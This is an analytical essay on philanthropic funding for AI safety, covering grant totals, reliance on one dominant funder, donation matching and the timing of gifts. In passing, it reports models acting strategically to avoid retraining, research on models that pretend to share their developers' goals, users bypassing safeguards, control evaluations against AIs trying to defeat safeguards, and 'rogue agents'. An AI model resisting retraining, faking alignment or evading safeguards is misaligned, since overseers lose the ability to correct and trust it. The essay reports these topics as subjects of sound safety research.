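Two releases in 2025 are better evidence. Anthropic put stricter safeguards on Claude Opus 4 than on any earlier model because its tests could no longer rule out that the model would help people make biological or chemical weapons. OpenAI added safeguards to GPT-5, which had reached the company's "High" threshold for the same kind of misuse. Both companies had written policies that tied capability levels to precautions. Google's response to the manipulation tests fits this pattern, since its safety framework already covered manipulation.

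These cases count against Barnes's claim that evaluations would not cause any action. They also support his other worry, because Anthropic and OpenAI responded to the results with safeguards but still released their models. The cases do not show that the benchmarks funded in 2024 were decisive, since both companies relied on many other tests, including their own.

The evidence on governments is weaker. Berger's review describes growing signs of danger during 2024, including models that acted strategically to avoid retraining. Yet politicians were less interested in AI safety than they had been in 2023. California's governor vetoed a bill that would have required risk assessments, and the US Senate's forums on AI led to no significant legislation. Early in 2025, the French government hosted an international AI summit that sidelined safety. California did pass a narrower law, SB 53, later that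 year, but it is hard to trace that law to any test result. Berger attributes the resistance partly to the rising economic stakes, the absence of large public harms and an organised lobby against regulation. A better benchmark might help officials who already want to act, but it would not remove any of those obstacles.

Evaluations also become outdated quickly. Berger noted in 2025 that new models regularly made benchmarks obsolete soon after their release. By March 2026, according to his next annual letter, the evaluation group METR was struggling to continue its best-known measurement, the length of tasks AI can complete, because models were solving nearly all its tasks. A donor who pays for a benchmark may therefore get useful warning from it for only a short time.

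### The funder changes course

In March 2025, less than five months after Barnes's post, Berger wrote that Open Philanthropy had spent too slowly on technical safety and was "now playing catchup". He said this was mainly because it had struggled to hire senior staff and had been disappointed with what earlier technical grants achieved. On the second point, he thought the funder had been too slow to notice that better AI was making safety research more productive, since researchers could now test predictions about dangerous behaviour on real models and try out remedies. Favaloro, who took over the technical grants in late 2024, had also reported finding surprisingly few excellent projects ready for funding.

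This supports Barnes on the amount of funding more than on its distribution. Berger listed the $25 million for benchmarks among the year's achievements and did not say that evaluations had crowded out other research. The second call for evaluations was open when his review appeared. If hiring and a lack of good proposals held back the other grants, cancelling the benchmark call might have left more money unspent.

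The main remedy was a separate call for technical research. Open Philanthropy's *Request for Proposals* offered roughly $40 million over five months, with more available if the applications were good enough. It covered 21 research areas and closed to most applicants in April 2025. Grants could range from $50,000 to $5 million, for anything from computing costs to a new institute. Most of the areas are what Barnes called direct work, including ways to stop users from bypassing a model's safeguards, experiments on models that pretend to share their developers' goals, and tools for detecting bad behaviour from a model's internal activity.

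Some of the areas would have been hard for Barnes to classify. "Control evaluations", for example, test whether a set of safeguards would hold against an AI trying to defeat them. Barnes counts evaluations as investment, but he lists control as direct work. Measuring danger and reducing it are harder to separate in such projects, because engineers can't improve a safeguard without testing it. The call also set a high bar for entirely new approaches to aligning superintelligent systems, so it was less open to some kinds of direct work than to others.

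The call helped raise the funder's technical safety grants from $46 million in 2024 to $157 million in 2025, spread over more than 200 grants. Coefficient Giving has not broken that total down the way Barnes did. The rest would fall below the $62.1 million of 2022 only if evaluations took more than 60% of the total, which is unlikely given how much of the call was for other work.

Some of the money went to individual academics. The computer scientist Huan Sun won two grants through the call for research on misaligned systems, according to a university notice reproduced by Granted AI. Other grants began with a conversation. Mendel says that a researcher, Jason Gross, asked for $10,000 to run an experiment. Mendel encouraged him to plan something bigger, and he and a colleague received $1 million. The two later founded Theorem, a company that develops mathematical methods for proving that software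 does what it should.

Measurements of AI progress also influenced the funder. In his 2026 letter, Berger admitted he had at first doubted whether work on AI risk was as important or tractable as his colleagues believed. He had expected progress to slow, and changed his mind partly because measures of capability kept rising. Direct experience of AI tools and the rapid growth of AI companies' revenue also persuaded the organisation to move faster. Still, trends in test results helped make a funder more willing to pay for safeguards, which is close to the effect predicted in the 2024 Open Philanthropy reply.

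By 2026, single grants exceeded the yearly totals Barnes had compared. Coefficient Giving approved $160 million for Resolution, a new alignment research organisation led by Geoffrey Irving, and its staff recommended more than $70 million over two years for Redwood Research, which works on control. Barnes would presumably have counted both as direct work. He would probably have counted two others as investment: $68 million for Epoch AI, which tracks AI progress and builds benchmarks, and $10 million for an institute to draw leading mathematicians into AI safety. Coefficient Giving chose to publicise these grants, so they are a poor guide to how it divides its money overall between the two classes. But the Resolution grant alone is more than two and a half times everything Barnes counted outside evaluations in 2022.

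## Dependence on one large funder, and what smaller donors can do

Barnes's grant analysis shows how much the whole field changes when Open Philanthropy changes what it funds. He criticised the mix of grants but did not argue that one funder should have less influence. He did not argue this in his announcement of the guide either, where he urged philanthropists in general to step in. His interview with the Future of Life Institute ends with a segment on patient philanthropy, which means investing money now to give away later.

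On its 2026 programme page, which does not carry Barnes's name, Founders Pledge objects that a few large funders dominate giving on catastrophic risks. It says it brings in other donors so that critical work doesn't depend on any one of them. Much smaller fields can have the same problem. Unofficial diplomacy between the United States and rival powers gets only $1 million to $4 million a year from philanthropists, and Founders Pledge is one of the largest donors, so that field would also be in trouble if Founders Pledge lost interest.

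### How one funder's limits become the field's

In June 2024, the month Barnes announced his guide, Good Ventures decided to stop funding a handful of sub-causes that made up less than 5% of its annual giving. Berger apologised to the affected groups and called heavy reliance on one funder a structural risk. A cut that is small for Good Ventures can remove most of the income of a group with no other large donor.

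Moskovitz explained that every cause he funded took some of his energy as well as his money, and that he found this energy harder to spare for work he wasn't convinced by. That is a sensible way for one person to give, but in a field with one dominant donor, his limited attention can close down a line of research.

Benjamin Todd, a co-founder of 80,000 Hours, helped choose grants in the Survival and Flourishing Fund's 2024 round. In *It looks like there are some good funding opportunities in AI safety*, he estimated that Good Ventures provided more than half of philanthropic funding for AI safety. He wrote that it had stopped funding many Republican-leaning think tanks, research on whether AI systems are sentient, outreach to high schools, and the rationality community, a movement centred on the website LessWrong.

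Other gaps had different causes. US foundations can't contribute to political campaigns. Many think tanks outside the United States (Todd thought there were more than 20) don't want to appear influenced by an American organisation. He also thought Good Ventures was probably giving too little to technical nonprofits such as FAR.AI, partly because Open Philanthropy had trouble hiring.

Todd guessed that many of the groups in these categories had access to only about a quarter of the available philanthropic money. He estimated that in the 2024 round they faced a funding bar (the least good per dollar that a funder will accept) 1.5 to 3 times higher than other groups did. For example, if Good Ventures accepts any project that does at least 10 units of good per $100,000, an excluded group would need a project that does 15 to 30 units to get money from someone else. If the bar is 30, the excluded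 group's 25-unit project gets nothing, while an 11-unit project in a category Good Ventures funds gets a grant.

The Survival and Flourishing Fund responded by granting over $19 million, more than the $5 million to $15 million it had planned. Todd thought good opportunities remained. For example, he would have been happy to see SecureBio, which works on biological risks, get $1 million instead of $250,000.

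His range is one person's estimate from one round, and it depends on scoring very different projects on a single scale. Good Ventures may also have been right about some of the work it dropped. If high-school outreach does little good, a lack of other funders doesn't make it worth funding. The higher bar is an opportunity only for donors who share Todd's view of the excluded work.

When Good Ventures excluded a group, Open Philanthropy could refer it to other donors. In *lukeprog's quick takes*, a critic told the Open Philanthropy grantmaker who posts as lukeprog that exclusion still meant a large loss of funding, because outside donors rejected most of the referred grants. The critic added that it also discouraged people from founding such groups.

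Good Ventures has since relaxed some of these exclusions. By October 2025, it was willing to support work on digital minds and to consider more right-of-centre AI policy groups case by case. A donor using Todd's list today should ask each group whether the funding gap still exists.

### When a second donor's dollar adds money

In October 2025, Open Philanthropy itself argued for more funders. It admitted it probably had blind spots, and gave its slowness on technical safety as an example. It was glad that a separate fund, the AI Safety Tactical Opportunities Fund, had been paying for some of that work in the meantime.

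Open Philanthropy also argued that who gives the money matters more in policy than in most charity. A conservative think tank is more credible to conservatives if its donors are conservatives, and a group working on European policy benefits from European donors. A French donor may therefore do more for a French AI policy group than an American foundation could with the same sum. Todd similarly advised donors outside the United States to look at groups in their own countries.

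The funder also argues that donations from others can allow it to give more, because many of its top grantees want only a minority of their money to come from a single source. If a group limits Good Ventures to half its income, each dollar from another donor allows Good Ventures to give about one more. Open Philanthropy calls this an implicit match, and it has also occasionally offered formal one-to-one matches.

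Whether a gift brings in more money depends on what Good Ventures would have done without it. Suppose a group could use $2 million a year and a new donor gives it $100,000. The table shows four possible results, in thousands of dollars.

| Situation | Other donors | Good Ventures | Group's total | Added by the gift |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The group limits Good Ventures to half | 600 → 700 | 600 → 700 | 1,200 → 1,400 | 200 |
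| Good Ventures fills whatever gap is left | 1,200 → 1,300 | 800 → 700 | 2,000 → 2,000 | 0 |
| Good Ventures has already fixed its grant | 600 → 700 | 400 → 400 | 1,000 → 1,100 | 100 |
| Good Ventures won't fund the group | 600 → 700 | 0 → 0 | 600 → 700 | 100 |

If Good Ventures fills whatever funding gap remains, the donor's $100,000 frees the same amount for Good Ventures' next-best grant, so the donor has in effect given the money to Good Ventures.

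Even a real match less than doubles the value of a donation if Good Ventures has a fixed budget, because the extra $100,000 it gives this group comes out of another grant. Say its least valuable grants do 1 unit of good per dollar and this group does *v* units. The donor's dollar does *v* units directly and moves one Good Ventures dollar from a 1-unit use to a *v*-unit use, for a total gain of *v* + (*v* − 1), or 2*v* − 1. If the group is only as good as those grants, *v* = 1 and the match adds nothing. At *v* = 2, the donor's dollar does 3 units of good. The match is worth more if Good Ventures would otherwise have left the money unspent for years, which was a real possibility when Open Philanthropy was spending too slowly in 2024.

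Open Philanthropy says it can typically recommend grants to outside donors that are 2 to 5 times as cost-effective as Good Ventures' marginal spending on AI safety. For matching alone to produce that range, *v* would have to be between 1.5 and 3, which is plausible for a strong group that has reached its limit on Good Ventures money. Open Philanthropy also has other reasons for its claim, including good projects that Good Ventures declines. But the claim is about grants it recommends to donors who ask for its advice, and it invites donors who give at least $250,000 a year to ask. The same multiple may not apply to someone who picks a well-known group and gives it $5,000.

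Small gifts also do little on their own to reduce a group's dependence on its largest funder. Todd says that one donor often supplies 80% of an organisation's funding. If that organisation receives $2 million a year, an extra $25,000 from someone else lowers the share to 79%. A smaller donor can do more by asking whether the group limits its largest funder's share, and whether that funder would cut its own grant in response to a new gift.

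### Too few grantmakers or too few projects

More donors will achieve little if the field has too few good projects to fund. Favaloro reported difficulty finding excellent projects, which supports that worry, but he also agreed that a shortage of grantmakers had held Open Philanthropy's technical team back for a year or two.

The shortage of staff seems to have partly caused the shortage of projects. Over the following year, the team roughly tripled in size and its grants grew at least as fast, and one of its grantmakers judged that each dollar did about as much good as before. But staff were judging their own grants, and better AI models had also made more research possible. Still, researchers are unlikely to write detailed proposals when they see little chance of funding, and some projects, like Jason Gross's, grow only when a grantmaker encourages them.

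Grantmakers remain scarce. In late 2025, Coefficient Giving's technical team had three people investigating grants, each responsible for roughly $50 million that year. Longview had six AI grantmakers, and estimates of the worldwide total range from 30 to 60. One sceptic doubted that the field needed many more grantmakers, because 50 for a field of about 1,400 people is already one for every 28, and many of those people work at companies or in government and need no grant.

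A Coefficient Giving grantmaker replied that the people already in the field are the wrong comparison, because much of the job is finding people who could work on AI safety if someone paid them, then helping them design a project and hire staff. This reply is convincing for new organisations but weaker for renewals. Grantmakers can approve some renewals quickly, though they may also spend time advising the groups they already fund.

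Smaller donors can be most useful in helping with this shortage. Todd suggests they act as "angel donors", who back new groups needing less than $250,000 and later pass the successful ones on to Open Philanthropy. He expected a large, busy funder to easily miss such groups, as well as individuals and urgent requests. But at least one Open Philanthropy team made many grants below $100,000 and aimed to decide on most within three months, so grant size alone doesn't explain what it misses. An angel donor's main advantage is knowing someone's work well enough to decide in a week. Donors without that knowledge can give through a fund that specialises in small grants, such as the AI Risk Mitigation Fund or Manifund's regranting programme, which gives individuals budgets to distribute.

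### New money from AI companies

The field is becoming less dependent on Coefficient Giving, the successor to Open Philanthropy. Open Philanthropy supplied 86% of the $85 million that McAleese's three surviving funds gave in 2022. Coefficient Giving supplied about 74% of the philanthropic total for 2025, and the forecasts for 2026 imply that its share will fall to 56%.

Coefficient Giving's true share for 2026 may be lower still. It is on track to give away $2 billion this year, according to TNW's *The nonprofit that investigated OpenAI’s rogue agents runs on a $36m grant*, but about half of that is for global health charities that GiveWell recommends. Giving the forecast $1 billion to AI safety would leave nothing for biosecurity or farm animals. If it gives AI safety $700 million instead, its share falls to 47%.

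Much larger sums may follow. Nan Ransohoff of the payments company Stripe estimated that the OpenAI Foundation, Anthropic's founders and Anthropic's employees hold about $370 billion meant for philanthropy. Giving away 10% a year would amount to $37 billion. Berger uses a similar figure, $40 billion, which depends on Anthropic and OpenAI listing their shares. Most of the money would presumably go to other causes, but even 5% of it would roughly double the $1.8 billion expected for AI safety in 2026.

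Anthropic's seven founders have each pledged to give away 80% of their wealth, which came to about $38 billion at the company's February 2026 valuation, but the pledges are not legally binding. New donors also need advisers, and many would be choosing from the same few dozen grantmakers, so money from several donors can still reflect much the same judgments. The OpenAI Foundation has already hired Jacob Trefethen from Coefficient Giving to lead its work on disease prevention, and Berger says the two organisations compare notes.

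A more serious problem is that the new donors' wealth depends on a few AI companies. A donor whose fortune is in Anthropic shares can fund interpretability research without reducing the value of those shares, but would lose money if a campaign to halt AI development succeeded. Some may fund such campaigns anyway, but anyone who wants a pause or tough regulation of the leading companies would be unwise to count on their support.

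The total will also rise and fall with share prices. Moskovitz and Tuna's fortune came from Facebook, but TNW points out that the next wave of money will come from shares in the companies that safety groups examine. Redwood Research, for example, which has a $36 million grant from Coefficient Giving, helped investigate the Hugging Face breach of July 2026, and its chief scientist and two METR researchers spent six days on OpenAI's premises. If those companies' shares fall, the budget for outside scrutiny may shrink when more of it is needed.

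That depends on why the shares fall. If AI progress stalls, the danger should grow more slowly too, and the field could manage with less money. The worse case is a price war or a recession that cuts the companies' value while their models keep improving. Groups that had hired staff because of Anthropic pledges would then lose funding they were counting on, as groups that relied on the FTX Future Fund did in 2022.

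### Giving now or later

Donors who would rather wait can give to Founders Pledge's Patient Philanthropy Fund, which pools contributions, invests them and holds them until they can do the most good, possibly decades from now. The fund is a poor fit for AI safety if Barnes is right about how soon highly capable systems will arrive.

The researchers Will MacAskill and Tom Davidson discuss a shorter wait in Forethought's *Should Philanthropists Save Their Money for the Intelligence Explosion?*. An intelligence explosion is a period in which AI systems rapidly speed up the development of better ones. MacAskill and Davidson argue that philanthropists who expect one could plausibly earn 10 to 100 times their money by investing first. They could then spend it on large numbers of AI researchers to work on neglected problems, such as defence against engineered pandemics, without the delays of recruiting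 people. On this view, philanthropists should spend most of their money during the explosion rather than before it.

MacAskill and Davidson also consider objections to waiting. Donors' values may change in the meantime, although they could guard against this by handing control to an independent foundation with fixed rules. By the time they give, other people's new money may have funded the best projects. MacAskill also worries that giving well on a large scale may require years of real-world trial and error, which no amount of AI labour could shorten.

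They consider the case for waiting much weaker for small donors. A billionaire who tried to spend everything this year would soon run out of good projects, while someone with $10,000 can give it all to the best one available. A small donor's money also matters less once the large donors arrive. Philanthropic funding for AI safety is on course to more than triple between 2025 and 2026. If the value of an extra dollar falls in proportion as total funding rises, $10,000 kept back in 2025 would have to grow to about $33,000 in a year to do as much good, and very few investments grow that fast. This calculation assumes that the projects get no better, which may be too pessimistic if AI makes research much cheaper.

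Todd also leaned towards giving early because he expected other donors to cover the most pressing gaps within a couple of years. He acknowledged that later projects might be even better if alignment research became able to absorb very large sums.

A donor who waits in order to give when AI money is scarce should hold assets other than AI shares. Those shares should rise if AI advances quickly, but that is also when Anthropic's founders and employees would have the most to give. If the shares fell, the donor's savings would shrink along with other donors'.

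Waiting a year or two can still make sense for a small donor who has no good opportunity yet. One Open Philanthropy grantmaker was saving personal donations in the hope of making one five-figure gift when the right project appeared. The grantmaker kept coming across very good projects that the large funders couldn't support, or couldn't support quickly enough.
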